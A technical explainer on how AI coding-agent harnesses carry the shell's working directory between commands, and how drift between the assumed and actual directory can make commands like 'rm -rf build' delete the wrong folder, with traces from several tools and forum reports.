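# Working-directory drift in persistent AI agent shell sessions

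## Background: working directories, agent shells and approval

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to a program that runs shell commands on a user's computer. Many of those commands refer to files by short names such as `build`. The operating system looks for `build` in the working directory, which it records separately for each running program. An earlier command can change the working directory, so someone who approves a later command may have a different folder in mind from the one the command will touch.

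Suppose Ana starts an agent in `/home/ana/shop`, the top folder of her project (its project root). Its `build` folder contains compiled files, which she can regenerate in a minute. Another folder, `installer`, also has a `build` folder, which holds packaging scripts that she wrote by hand and has not backed up. While looking into an installer problem, the agent runs `cd installer`. Ten commands later it proposes `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Ana assumes this means the compiled files and approves it. The shell is still in `installer`, so it deletes `/home/ana/shop/installer/build`. No error message appears because the command succeeded.

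### Processes and paths

A running program is a process, and each process has its own working directory. According to the Linux man page *chdir(2)*, a child process inherits its parent's working directory and keeps it when it loads a new program. The `chdir` system call changes the directory only of the process that calls it, so a later change by the child does not affect the parent, or vice versa.

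This is why `cd` has to be part of the shell. A shell such as Bash is itself a process, and it starts most commands (`ls`, `git`, `rm`) as children. If `cd` were a separate program, it would change its own directory and exit, leaving the shell's directory unchanged. The Open Group's *cd*, part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, therefore makes `cd` a shell built-in. It also lists some calls that don't affect the caller's directory, such as `find . -exec cd {} \;`, which runs `cd` outside the shell's process. For the same reason, a build script that Ana's shell launches as a child can change directory twenty times without changing the shell's directory.

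An absolute path starts with a slash and names the same place from any working directory. Any other path is relative. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the system starts at the root for an absolute path and at the working directory for a relative one, then looks up each component in turn. A relative path's resolved target is the absolute path it leads to. Every directory has an entry `.` for itself and an entry `..` for its parent, except that the root's `..` leads back to the root. From `/home/ana/shop/installer`, `build` and `./build` both lead to the hand-written scripts, while `../build` leads to the compiled files.

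The shorthand for the home directory, here `/home/ana`, is `~`. Bash replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the value of the variable `HOME`, as GNU's *Tilde Expansion* explains, and does so before the command starts. `rm` therefore receives `~/shop/build` as the absolute path `/home/ana/shop/build`. Bash leaves a quoted tilde unchanged, so `"~/build"` is a relative path through a folder literally named `~`. Typing `cd` with no argument takes the shell to the home directory.

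### What cd, pushd, popd and parentheses leave behind

The first example starts in `/home/ana/shop`. The second line of it runs wherever the first line left the shell.

```
cd installer
rm -rf build      # deletes /home/ana/shop/installer/build
```

`cd` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. According to the Open Group's text, it does print the new location after `cd -`, which returns to the previous directory, and when it finds the directory through a search list called `CDPATH`. When `cd` fails, it prints an error and the working directory stays the same.

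`pushd` changes directory too, but puts the new location on top of a stack of remembered ones. Again from `/home/ana/shop`:

```
pushd installer
rm -rf build      # deletes /home/ana/shop/installer/build
```

`popd` removes the top entry and moves the shell to the one below. Run after the `pushd` above, it undoes the move:

```
popd
rm -rf build      # deletes /home/ana/shop/build
```

GNU's *Directory Stack Builtins* specifies that `pushd` and `popd` print the directory stack when they succeed, so the output shows the directory change, whereas `cd` usually prints nothing. Running `pushd installer` from `~/shop` would print `~/shop/installer ~/shop`, with the current directory first. A `pushd` without a matching `popd` changes the shell's working directory as lastingly as `cd` does.

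Parentheses confine the change. Once more from `/home/ana/shop`:

```
(cd installer)
rm -rf build      # deletes /home/ana/shop/build
```

The parentheses make Bash run their contents in a subshell, which the GNU manual defines as a copy of the shell process. The copy changes to `installer` and then exits, so the original shell's directory doesn't change. For a task that needs a particular directory, Greg's Wiki, a long-standing guide to Bash, recommends `(cd /foo || exit 1; tar ...)`, where `exit 1` abandons the task if the `cd` fails.

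Unlike parentheses, curly braces group commands without creating a subshell, according to GNU's section on command grouping, so `{ cd installer; }` changes the shell's working directory. A pipeline creates subshells even without parentheses, so `cd installer | cat` leaves the working directory unchanged. Agents constantly write `cd installer && npm test`, which has neither parentheses nor a pipe, so the shell changes to `installer` for the test and stays there afterwards.

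### The agent's command cycle

A language model produces text and cannot run anything itself. The program around it, which runs its commands, asks for approval and returns the output, is the harness; Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two well-known ones. The model requests a command through a function that the harness offers, the shell tool. Combining the round trip in Anthropic's *Bash tool* with the approval step in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this cycle:

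1. The model returns a request that contains a command, for example `rm -rf build`.
2. The harness checks its permission rules and may ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the command.
3. The shell runs the command.
4. The harness sends the printed output back to the model, which requests another command or ends with a message to the user.

Nothing changes on disk before the third step (UT Austin, *Coding agent fundamentals*, lecture slides, 2026). If the approver refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of output and typically tries something else (Anthropic, *Agent loop*).

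Ana clicked "allow", but the second step does not always involve a person. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user before running shell commands, but users can also store permission for particular commands (a saved approval), and later matching commands then run without a prompt. In Auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. From version 2.1.283, Auto is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions.

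Whether a `cd` in one command affects the next depends on the shell tool. Anthropic's page describes a persistent session, in which a single Bash process stays alive and keeps its working directory between commands. After `cd /tmp && pwd`, for example, a separate call to `pwd` still prints `/tmp`. Other tools start a new shell for each command. In one such agent tool, a `cd` inside a command does not persist, according to its description on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust.

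### What the model has to go on

The model keeps no memory between requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper built around a research prototype called Ark, explains that the harness must therefore resend the relevant context every time, including earlier commands and their output. In Codex, the opening message contains the working directory's absolute path and the name of the user's shell as plain text, as Bolin (2026) shows in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model reads that path the same way it reads the user's request.

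Research on simulating such environments has a compact notation for the gap between text and machine. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), an action $a_t$ turns the state $s_t$ of the environment into a new state and also produces an observation. In simplified form:

$$(s_t, a_t) \longrightarrow (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$$

The agent chooses its next action from the history of actions and observations, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which does not include the state $s_t$. The paper's example of a change that the observation may not reveal is the deletion of a file. A plain `cd` is another, since it changes the working directory and prints nothing. In Ana's case, both commands that mattered printed nothing.

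Most shells print a prompt before each command, and the prompt usually includes the current directory, which helps a person at a terminal keep track of it. Some agents see the prompt too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), another paper on simulated environments, counts it as part of what a terminal agent observes. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, however, feeds commands to Bash through a pipe. Bash prints no prompt in that mode, so `cd installer` returns no text.

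The model can still often work out where the shell is by tracking its earlier commands, since the history includes its own `cd installer`. It can also request `pwd`, which prints the current directory. But when a long session approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which could omit a `cd` from an hour earlier.

In *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, Rapoport (2026) measured how often models act on outdated information about the machine. The work was done for Backslash Security, a company that sells protection for coding agents. In one test, the agent read a configuration file that pointed to a development database. Rapoport then switched the Git branch, which made the same file point to production, and asked for a routine clean-up that included running `./reset_db.sh`. The databases were simulated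 with small text files in a container. Claude Sonnet 5 emptied the production database in 10 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 5 of 12 and restored the data each time; in the other 7, it read the file again and stopped. In control runs without the branch switch, production stayed intact.

Rapoport lists the working directory among the facts that can go stale in this way but did not test it. The experiment's failure rates do not apply directly to working directories, because an outside event changed the file unannounced, whereas an agent's `cd` appears in its own history. The approver faces the same problem in both cases, however, because the command text does not identify its target. The text `./reset_db.sh` was the same for either database, just as `rm -rf build` is the same for either folder.

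### Directory drift and three other faults

The actual directory is the one in which a command runs. The assumed directory is the one in which the approver expects it to run, or the one for which the model wrote it. Directory drift is a difference between the two that arises during a session. Huang (2026), in *Agentic AI*, gives a minimal example in which an agent runs `cd /tmp` in its fifth turn and `cat README.md` in its sixth. Huang argues that the harness should convert every relative path to an absolute one before any disk access. If the harness passes the command to the shell as plain text, the operating system resolves the path, but only after any approval has been given.

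*Bug Report*, a user's post on Google's AI developer forum, uses "directory drift" more loosely, to describe an agent that reads or edits files in a different project from the one the user asked about. A changed working directory could cause this, but so could an agent picking up a file from the wrong editor window.

A session can also start outside the directory that the task requires. *Continuous Context Management* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, reports a task in which the agent had to list the files that Git tracks in `/home/user/demo_repo`. An untrained model's first two commands failed because they ran outside that folder; it then changed directory and finished the task. One of the trained versions took the failure to mean that no repository existed, and needlessly initialized Git again. Both models saw an error, but a deletion run in the wrong directory produces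 no such error if it finds a folder with the expected name.

Three other faults can delete the wrong folder and look much like drift afterwards. If the same command still deletes the wrong folder when run from the assumed directory, drift was not the cause.

**A wrong absolute path.** If the model writes `rm -rf /home/ana/shop-old/build` when it should have written `shop`, the working directory plays no part.

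**A wrongly expanded tilde or variable** can make a command target the wrong path whatever the working directory is. If the variable `OUT` is empty, for example, `rm -rf "$OUT/build"` becomes `rm -rf /build`. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* traces the deletion of a developer's home directory in December 2025 to a tilde. The variable `PWD` is an exception because it normally holds the shell's current directory. `rm -rf "$PWD/build"` expands to an absolute path but can still delete the wrong directory if the shell has drifted.

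**Symbolic links.** A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that points to another place. If `cache` in Ana's project root links to `/srv/shared/cache`, then `rm -rf cache/*` deletes shared files even though the shell is in the folder she expects. After `cd cache`, `..` can also refer to different folders depending on the command. The shell records the path it took, so `cd ..` returns to `/home/ana/shop`. `rm` follows the real folder structure, so running `rm -rf ../build` from inside `cache` would delete `/srv/shared/build`.

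## How agent tools carry the directory from one command to the next

A `cd installer` can change which `build` folder an `rm -rf build` deletes ten commands later, depending on how the harness runs commands. Some harnesses run every command in the same shell, so the directory carries over. Some start a new shell for each command, but record the directory where it finished and start the next one there. Others take the directory as a separate field in every request, so a `cd` doesn't affect later commands.

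### One live shell

The documentation for the Bash tool in Anthropic's API contains a short Python implementation for developers who build their own harness. It works like this:

1. The harness starts one Bash process and keeps a pipe open to its input and another to its output.
2. For each command, the harness writes the command into the input pipe, followed by an `echo` that prints a marker line.
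3. The harness reads the output until the marker appears and returns everything before it to the model.
4. The next command goes to the same Bash process.

For `cd installer`, Bash receives something like this:

```
cd installer
echo DONE_3f9c
```

The marker is needed because a pipe to a live process never signals that one command's output has ended. The sample code generates a new random marker for each command, so ordinary output won't contain it by accident.

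This harness does not query Bash for its current directory or keep its own record of it. The Bash process keeps the directory, along with the shell's variables and directory stack, so `popd` can undo a `pushd` from an hour earlier. The model can also request several commands in one response, and Anthropic tells developers to run these in order in the same session. A `cd` in one of them then applies to the commands after it, which the model wrote before any output showed whether the `cd` had worked.

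A command that never finishes, such as one that waits for a password, blocks the session because its marker never arrives. The documentation therefore recommends a deadline, which is 30 seconds in the sample. When the deadline passes, the harness kills Bash and everything the command started, then launches a new Bash. The sample doesn't specify a directory for the new process, so it inherits the harness's directory, which is `/home/ana/shop` if Ana started the harness there.

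Suppose an agent is working in `installer` when a slow test hits the deadline. The new shell starts in the project root, but the error message mentions only the time limit. A later `rm -rf build` would delete the compiled files in the root, even if the model meant the `build` folder inside `installer`. When the model requests a restart, however, the sample does report that the session has restarted.

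If `installer` doesn't exist, `cd installer || exit 1` ends the persistent shell that every later command needs, rather than just a script or subshell. The sample code then can't run anything else until the harness restarts the shell.

### A new shell that starts where the last one finished

Two open-source agent tools for the Rust programming language, Astrid and Cersei, start a new shell for each command and still make `cd` last. They do this by adding a few lines to whatever the model requests. In simplified form, Astrid turns `cd installer` into this:

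```
cd installer
status=$?
echo MARKER
pwd
exit $status
```

Astrid starts Bash in the recorded directory and runs these lines. Astrid then returns the text before the marker to the model and stores the path after the marker as the starting directory for the next command. The Bash process exits, and its variables and directory stack are lost. A `popd` in the next command fails because the new shell has an empty stack.

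The `status` line saves the command's exit status, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded or failed. Bash runs `pwd` even if the command fails, so `cd installer && npm test` leaves the agent in `installer` whether or not the tests pass.

Astrid keeps the old directory if the shell stops before it reaches `pwd`. In `cd installer && npm test || exit 1`, for example, a failed test triggers the `exit`, so Bash never prints the marker. `set -e`, which makes a script stop at the first error, has the same effect, as does a timeout, which both tools set at two minutes by default and ten at most. The model's history then shows a successful `cd installer`, but the next command starts in the old directory. Astrid's tests cover a plain `cd` and a timeout, but not a `cd` followed by an early exit.

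Cersei uses the same method, with some differences that affect the directory:

- It puts its extra code on the same line as the model's command, after a semicolon. If the command ends in a comment, as in `cd installer # packaging scripts`, the shell treats the extra code as part of the comment and Cersei forgets the `cd`.
- It asks for `sh` rather than Bash, although the tool's name is "Bash". On Debian and Ubuntu, `sh` is normally a smaller shell called Dash, which has no `pushd`. There, `pushd installer` fails and the directory stays the same.
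- Developers can attach a sandbox, in which case Cersei passes it only the command and the time limit. It neither sends the recorded directory nor reads a new one back. The tool's description, which the model reads, still says that the directory persists.

The two tools can also handle `cd ..` differently after a symbolic link. In a live shell, `cd ..` from Ana's linked `cache` folder leads back to her project root. But after `cd cache`, Astrid starts the next Bash process directly in the link's target, `/srv/shared/cache`. That process has no record of the link, so `cd ..` leads to `/srv/shared`, and a later `rm -rf build` would target `/srv/shared/build`. Cersei avoids this by running `cd` with the recorded path inside each new shell.

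Both harnesses obtain the actual directory after every completed command, but they remove the path from the output they send to the model. After a plain `cd installer`, the model receives only a note that there was no output. Neither harness checks whether the new directory belongs to the project, so after `cd ~` the next command starts in `/home/ana`.

### Claude Code's rules

Claude Code also runs each command in a separate process, even though Anthropic's API documentation describes a live shell. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives these rules for the directory:

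- In the main session, a `cd` carries over to later Bash commands as long as the new directory is inside the project directory or an additional working directory. Users add such directories with `--add-dir`, `/add-dir` or the `additionalDirectories` setting.
- After a `cd` to anywhere else, Claude Code returns to the project directory for the next command. The model sees this reset as a notice at the end of the output: `Shell cwd was reset to <dir>`.
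- Subagent sessions never carry over a directory change.
- Setting `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR=1` turns off carry-over, so every Bash command starts in the project directory.

The reset and the setting also apply to PowerShell commands. Environment variables do not carry over, so an `export` in one command has no effect on the next.

A subagent is a second agent that handles part of the task in its own conversation. If the main agent starts in `/home/ana/shop` and runs `cd installer` and then `rm -rf build` as separate commands, it deletes `/home/ana/shop/installer/build`. If a subagent does the same, it deletes `/home/ana/shop/build`, because its directory change does not carry over to the next command. The main agent receives only the subagent's final text, not its commands or their output.

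The reset always leads to the project directory, even if the agent was somewhere else before. Suppose the agent is in `installer` and runs `cd /tmp && ls` to look at a log file. Its next command starts in the project directory, `/home/ana/shop`. The notice gives the new location, but it is only one line at the end of a listing, and the model has to take account of it.

These rules make it hard for an earlier `cd` to leave Claude Code in Ana's home directory. If the agent runs `cd` with no argument, it lands in `/home/ana`. That is outside the project, so Claude Code resets to `/home/ana/shop`, and a later `rm -rf build` deletes `/home/ana/shop/build`. In Astrid, Cersei or a live shell, the same two commands would delete `/home/ana/build`.

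The reset does not always protect Ana's home directory. If she had started Claude Code in `/home/ana`, or added that directory with `/add-dir`, `cd ~` would stay within bounds and carry over to the next command. The reset also happens only after a command finishes, so `cd ~ && rm -rf build` deletes `build` from the home directory first. The reset has no effect on `rm -rf ~/build`, which names the home directory explicitly.

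Claude Code has the same default timeout of two minutes, but it usually moves a slow command to the background instead of killing it. It does stop some commands at the limit, including any that start with `sleep` or run `git` anywhere in the command. When a command moves to the background, any `cd`, `pushd`, `popd` or `chdir` inside it doesn't carry over to the session. The result includes a note that explains this and gives the session's directory. According to Anthropic, the note is meant to stop Claude from acting on a directory change that didn't happen. The API sample's timeout message has no such note.

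In Claude Code, the agent can also change directory with the `EnterWorktree` tool, which creates or enters a Git worktree (a second checkout of the same repository in its own folder). This moves the working directory of the whole session, and `ExitWorktree` returns it to the original one. Claude Code asks for approval before it enters a worktree outside `.claude/worktrees/`.

Claude Code can run users' own scripts, called hooks, when certain events occur. One such event is `CwdChanged`, which Anthropic describes as a change of working directory, for example after a `cd`. A hook can therefore respond to a directory change even when the command printed nothing. Claude's file-reading tool doesn't need to track the working directory, because its instructions require absolute paths.

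### The directory as a field of each request

OpenAI's Codex models work with a shell tool that separates the command from its location. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* prints the tool's definition, which has one field for the command and another, `workdir`, for the directory. To delete the hand-written scripts, a model would request:

```
command: rm -rf build
workdir: /home/ana/shop/installer
```

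According to the tool's description, the model should set `workdir` every time and avoid `cd` "unless absolutely necessary". A `cd` inside a command still works, but only until that command ends, so the request after `cd installer` starts in its own `workdir`.

But the definition makes `workdir` optional, so the harness needs a default. The commit that added the field to a newer Codex tool, *feat: add workdir to unified_exec*, uses the directory attached to the user's current turn, which is the project root if Ana started Codex there. OpenAI's sample code for an older shell tool uses the harness process's directory when the field is empty. The Codex commit also makes Codex's record of each command show the directory from the field, instead of always showing the turn's directory.

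*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter harness, built for its experiments. The harness's Bash tool has an optional `cwd` field, which defaults to the top folder of the workspace, and the harness rejects any value outside the workspace. That check applies only to the field, so a command could still begin with `cd /tmp`. The study's classification of agent actions includes a category for calls that consist only of `cd`, `pushd` or `pwd`, although a call with only `cd` or `pushd` would accomplish nothing in this harness.

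Codex also has a tool called `exec_command`, which can open a terminal that stays alive for interactive programs, and a companion tool, `write_stdin`, which sends input to it. If the model starts Bash this way and then enters `cd installer`, the change lasts as long as the terminal does, as in Anthropic's sample. `workdir` sets only the terminal's starting directory.

The harness can also mishandle a directory field. The code editor Cursor has a `working_directory` field for its agent's shell. In *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that commands ran outside the specified directory. Cursor's staff first asked whether the model was filling in the field incorrectly, which had been the more common cause in the past. They later found that the editor was silently overriding the value.

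### One sequence under each design

The table shows the folder in which the next command would begin after each command in a series. The series starts in `/home/ana/shop`, and each command is sent as a separate request. All the folders are inside `shop`, and the commands use full paths so that they work from any folder. The live shell is Anthropic's API sample with the recommended deadline. The last column assumes that the model leaves the directory field empty and that the default is the project root.

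| Command | Live shell | Claude Code, main session | Astrid | Field left empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `cd ~/shop/installer` | `installer` | `installer` | `installer` | `shop` |
| `pushd ~/shop/docs` | `docs` | `docs` | `docs` | `shop` |
| `popd` | `installer` | `docs`, after an error | `docs`, after an error | `shop`, after an error |
| `(cd ~/shop/web && ls)` | `installer` | `docs` | `docs` | `shop` |
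| `cd ~/shop/web && npm test` (the tests fail) | `web` | `web` | `web` | `shop` |
| `cd ~/shop/docs && npm start` (runs past the time limit) | `shop`, after a restart | `web` | `web` | `shop` |
| `cd ~/shop/docs; exit 1` | no shell until a restart, then `shop` | not documented | `web` | `shop` |

Cersei matches Astrid in every row if `sh` is Bash. Under Dash, it would stay in `installer` through the `pushd`, `popd` and parentheses rows.

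Two of the Claude Code entries are inferences. The carry-over rule mentions only `cd`, but the timeout rule also lists `pushd` and `popd`. Listing them would be pointless if their directory changes never carried over, so they probably do. The carry-over rule also has no exception for a `cd` followed by a failing command, so the directory after the failed tests is probably `web`.

After `popd`, the tools are in different directories. If the agent then ran `rm -rf build`, the live shell would delete `installer/build`, Claude Code and Astrid would delete `docs/build`, and a tool with an empty directory field would delete `build` in the project root. An approver who had read the whole command history and knew Bash well would predict `installer/build`, which is right only for the live shell. In the other tools, the `popd` error is a useful warning, but it reports only that the directory stack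 is empty, not what the current directory is.

The pattern reverses in the `npm start` row, where Claude Code and Astrid stay in `web`, while the live shell returns to the project root because the harness had to kill it. In Claude Code, the slow command keeps running in `docs`, so for a while the session has two processes with different working directories.

### The case for persistence, and its costs

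In *Orchestral AI*, Roman and Roman (2026) argue that a shell tool should preserve its working directory between calls. The command tool in Orchestral, their Python framework for building agents, can preserve both the directory and environment variables.

Roman and Roman argue that language models learn about command lines from training data that records people using them, and people type `cd` once and then stay where they are. A tool that also stays in the new directory matches this pattern, so the model has less to keep track of. They call this "LLM-UX", the user experience from the model's side, and say that it improves reliability on command-line tasks.

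That seems plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and neither do Fan and colleagues. They compared 176 combinations of models and harness settings, but their shell tool handled the directory the same way in all of them.

The argument also depends on which model uses the tool. OpenAI likewise advises developers to stay close to what its model was trained on, and recommends its own shell tool, which has the `workdir` field. A model trained extensively on that tool may well tend to supply a directory with each command. If so, the best design could differ between a Codex model and one trained mostly on human terminal sessions.

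A persistent session is useful partly because it keeps variables as well as the directory. Setting up a Python environment, for example, changes variables that later commands need, and repeating the setup in every command is tedious. Claude Code carries the directory over but drops the variables, and Anthropic advises users to activate such environments before they launch it.

The main drawback of a persistent shell is that a command's effect depends on what ran before it. To predict which directory `rm -rf build` will delete, one must know every earlier `cd` and how the harness handles failures, timeouts and resets. Orchestral hides this information from the model by design. It separates fields that the model fills in from internal state that the model cannot see, and Roman and Roman give the persistent terminal as an example of what hidden state makes possible. The model can still run `pwd`,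 but nothing prompts it to. Developers using Orchestral can turn persistence off.

A remembered directory can also stop existing. An agent might change into a temporary folder, finish its work and delete the folder by its absolute path. A Cursor user described this in *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, and Cursor's staff confirmed that later commands fail silently or hang. Astrid can't start a process in a missing folder, so every later command fails with an error, even a `cd` to somewhere else. Cersei tries to enter the missing folder, hides the error and runs the command in the directory where the session began. If that is Ana's project root, an `rm -rf build` meant for the temporary folder deletes the project's `build` folder instead and reports success. Fan and colleagues' tool returns an error if a request names a missing folder, so the model can correct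 the path in its next request.

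## How the actual directory departs from the assumed one

The model and the approver have to predict where the next command will run, whether the harness keeps one live shell, records the directory between commands or takes it as a field. In the traces below, each line is a separate command unless a semicolon or `&&` joins two. The first command starts in `/home/ana/shop`, and the comments give the assumed and actual directories for the last command.

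### A move that nobody undid

```
cd installer && npm install
(ten commands that use absolute paths)
rm -rf build
# assumed: /home/ana/shop
# actual:  /home/ana/shop/installer
```

This is what happened to Ana. In a live shell, a `pushd installer` without a `popd` has the same effect. The blog post *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir* reports that a `cd` in Claude Code lasts for the rest of the session, but the model's later commands don't account for it.

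This mistake is more likely in projects with several components, because each component has its own commands. *Stateless Tools*, a page of advice on programming with AI, describes a TypeScript project with `common`, `backend` and `frontend` folders. Cursor's agent had to `cd` into a component to run its tests, and then lost track of where it was. Opening a single component as the workspace worked much better. *Stateless Tools* calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 "very bad" at tracking the directory, but that model is far behind current ones.

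Sometimes the mistake is harmless because the command can't find its target. In *Agent forgets current location in folderstructure*, a Cursor user describes an agent that was already in `backend` and wanted to run a script there. It tried `cd backend && node scripts/…`, then `node backend/scripts/…`. It then ran `pwd`, its PowerShell equivalent and `ls` before finally running `node scripts/…`. If `backend` had contained another folder called `backend`, the first attempt might have run a different script.

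### A move that did not last

```
(cd installer && npm install)
rm -rf build
# assumed: /home/ana/shop/installer
# actual:  /home/ana/shop
```

A `cd` inside parentheses changes the directory only in a subshell, so later commands run in the wrong place if the model writes them as though the change had lasted. An earlier `cd` is also lost, even without parentheses, in a Claude Code subagent or in a Codex request that leaves `workdir` empty.

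Claude Code's main session also discards some directory changes that look permanent. According to Anthropic's documentation, a `cd` carries over only from a foreground command that exits with status 0, the code for success. A failing test therefore cancels the move:

```
cd installer && npm test     # one test fails
rm -rf build
# assumed: /home/ana/shop/installer
# actual:  /home/ana/shop
```

By the same rule, a failed `cd ~/shop/web && npm test` leaves Claude Code in its previous directory, not in `web` as inferred earlier. A command can also exit with a nonzero status when nothing is wrong. `grep` does this when it finds no match, so `cd installer && grep -r TODO .` should change the session's directory only if `grep` finds a TODO.

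### A cd that fails or goes nowhere

```
cd instaler; rm -rf build    # misspelled folder
# assumed: /home/ana/shop/installer
# actual:  /home/ana/shop
```

A semicolon runs the second command even if the first one fails, whereas `&&` would have stopped the deletion. The same risk exists when the model requests both commands in one response. Some commands also end in `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, so the model may never see them.

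Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. The agent started in `/app`. In its second step, it searched for the repository and tried to enter it:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)")
cd "$REPO_DIR"
# assumed: the repository
# actual:  /app
```

The commands printed nothing, and the agent took this to mean they had succeeded. It wrote every page of the site in `/app`. At step 23, `git add -A` finally reported that the folder was not in a Git repository.

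Zhao and colleagues call this a `cd` that failed silently, but `cd` normally prints an error when it fails, so it is more likely that the search found nothing. `dirname` turns an empty result into `.`, the current directory, and `cd .` succeeds without changing the directory. In that case `&&` would not have helped, because no command failed.

### An empty variable that leads home

```
OUT=/home/ana/shop/installer
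cd $OUT && rm -rf build
# assumed: /home/ana/shop/installer
# actual:  /home/ana
```

This trace works as intended in a live shell. In Claude Code or Astrid, the second command runs in a new shell, where `OUT` no longer exists. Bash drops an empty, unquoted variable from the command, leaving a plain `cd`. That command succeeds and moves the shell to Ana's home directory, so the `&&` lets the deletion run there. As with `cd ~ && rm -rf build`, Claude Code resets the directory only after the deletion.

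Quoting the variable changes the outcome but doesn't make the command safe. When `OUT` is empty or unset, `cd "$OUT"` passes an empty argument to `cd`. In most versions of Bash, `cd` then leaves the directory unchanged and reports success, so the command deletes `/home/ana/shop/build`. In every case, the model's text contains the right path, but in the command before the one that needs it.

### Resets and restarts

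```
cd installer
npm test                     # hangs, so the harness restarts the shell
rm -rf build
# assumed: /home/ana/shop/installer
# actual:  /home/ana/shop
```

The timeout in Anthropic's API sample has this result, and so does Claude Code's reset after a look at `/tmp`. An approver who searched the history for the latest directory change inside the project would find `cd installer` and wrongly conclude that the shell was still in that directory.

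### Sessions that start in the wrong place

```
rm -rf build                 # first command; the editor shows /home/ana/shop
# assumed: /home/ana/shop
# actual:  /home/ana
```

A session can start in a different directory from the one the agent assumes. This isn't strictly drift, because the difference exists before the first command, but a delete command with a relative path can still remove the wrong folder, and the command history won't show why.

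In *Antigravity fails to set Project Root as Current Working Directory*, a user of Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, reported that the working directory stayed at the user's home directory after they opened the editor from a desktop shortcut or application menu and then opened a project folder. Passing the project's path on the command line, as in `antigravity /path/to/project`, made no difference. The only workaround was to `cd` to the project in a terminal and run `antigravity .` there each time.

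The user noticed because MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools, failed to start, and the agent often ignored the project's local rules. Ignoring those rules could make a deletion more likely, since a user might write "ask before deleting anything" there.

Cursor has had a similar fault. In *How to set current directory?*, a user started the editor with `cursor .` and found that the agent's `find` commands ran in the home directory. Cursor's staff said that a fix had come out around January 9, 2026, and that the user's version, 2.2.44, predated it. The user updated to 2.3.34 and still saw the problem.

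When several projects are open, the shell can start in a different project from the one the user means. One Cursor user asked the agent to inspect a repository called `rocci-app`, but the first folder in the workspace was another repository, `rocci`. The agent's first Git listing came from `rocci`. The agent noticed the mismatch and started again.

### A working directory that no longer exists

```
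cd .claude/worktrees/fix
npm test
git worktree remove /home/ana/shop/.claude/worktrees/fix
npm test
# assumed: /home/ana/shop
# actual:  a folder that no longer exists
```

Agents often work in Git worktrees and remove them when they finish, which can leave the shell pointing at a deleted directory. *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes* describes this happening repeatedly in Cursor 3.8.23 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. After removing the worktree, the agent said that the shell was unresponsive and asked the user to run the command by hand. It recovered when the user told it to use a proper working directory. Cursor's staff agreed that the tool should notify the model when a directory no longer exists.

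Inklings Codex's *Worktree Cleanup CWD Trap*, a page of project notes, describes a more severe failure in Claude Code. After the agent removed the worktree it was in, every later Bash call failed, including `cd /`. Astrid has the same problem.

These failures are mostly a nuisance, because a command that doesn't run can't delete anything. They become dangerous when the harness silently falls back to another folder, as Cersei does.

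### When the harness itself is wrong

In all the traces so far, someone who knew the starting directory, the complete history and the harness's rules could work out the actual directory. That information isn't enough if the harness ignores the directory it receives.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the model's request, including its working directory, as the intended action and ask whether the program that runs receives the same action. If the model forgets an old `cd`, the harness still carries out the request correctly, and the mistake is the model's. If the request names `backend` but the command runs in the project root, the fault lies between the model and the shell.

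Cursor users reported exactly that throughout much of 2026. The April report, *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, has simple reproduction steps:

1. Open a project that has a `backend` folder.
2. Ask the agent to run `pwd` with `working_directory` set to that folder.
3. Compare the path that `pwd` prints with the path in the request.

Both `pwd` and a Python command that read the current directory from the operating system printed the project root, but Cursor's session data later listed `backend` as the current directory.

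The user reproduced the fault with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in version 3.1.10. Staff found in the logs that both models had sent the right path. They couldn't reproduce the fault in the latest version and asked the user to update. The fault persisted in 3.1.15, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on a colleague's computer. Staff then suggested the Nightly build, which they thought might contain a fix. That build didn't fix it either, and they escalated the report.

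In a second thread about this fault, *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, a user with 20 folders open in one window asked for new subfolders in `repo-b`. The agent requested the right directory, but the command created the subfolders in `repo-a`, the first folder in the workspace. The tool's output ended with a line naming `repo-b` as the current directory. Staff confirmed the bug, said they had identified the cause, and recommended starting each command with `cd` and an absolute path.

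Later reports describe variations on the same fault:

| Cursor version | Setup | Directory requested | Directory used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5.17 (May) | seven repositories, macOS | another repository | the first repository |
| 3.11.13 (July) | two worktrees of one repository, macOS | the second worktree | the workspace root, for commands that change things |
| 3.17.8 | 17 folders, Ubuntu | another folder | the first folder |
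| 3.18.9 (late August) | sandboxed commands, Linux | a subfolder | apparently unchanged |

The May report, *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The user had warned the agent that its starting directory was misleading. The agent requested `repo-B`, but its Git commands returned the branch and untracked files of `repo-A`. The output line still named `repo-B`, but the shell's `PWD` variable held the path of `repo-A`. When the agent put `cd` and the absolute path inside the command, it got the right repository. The 3.18.9 report is a separate thread, *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox*.

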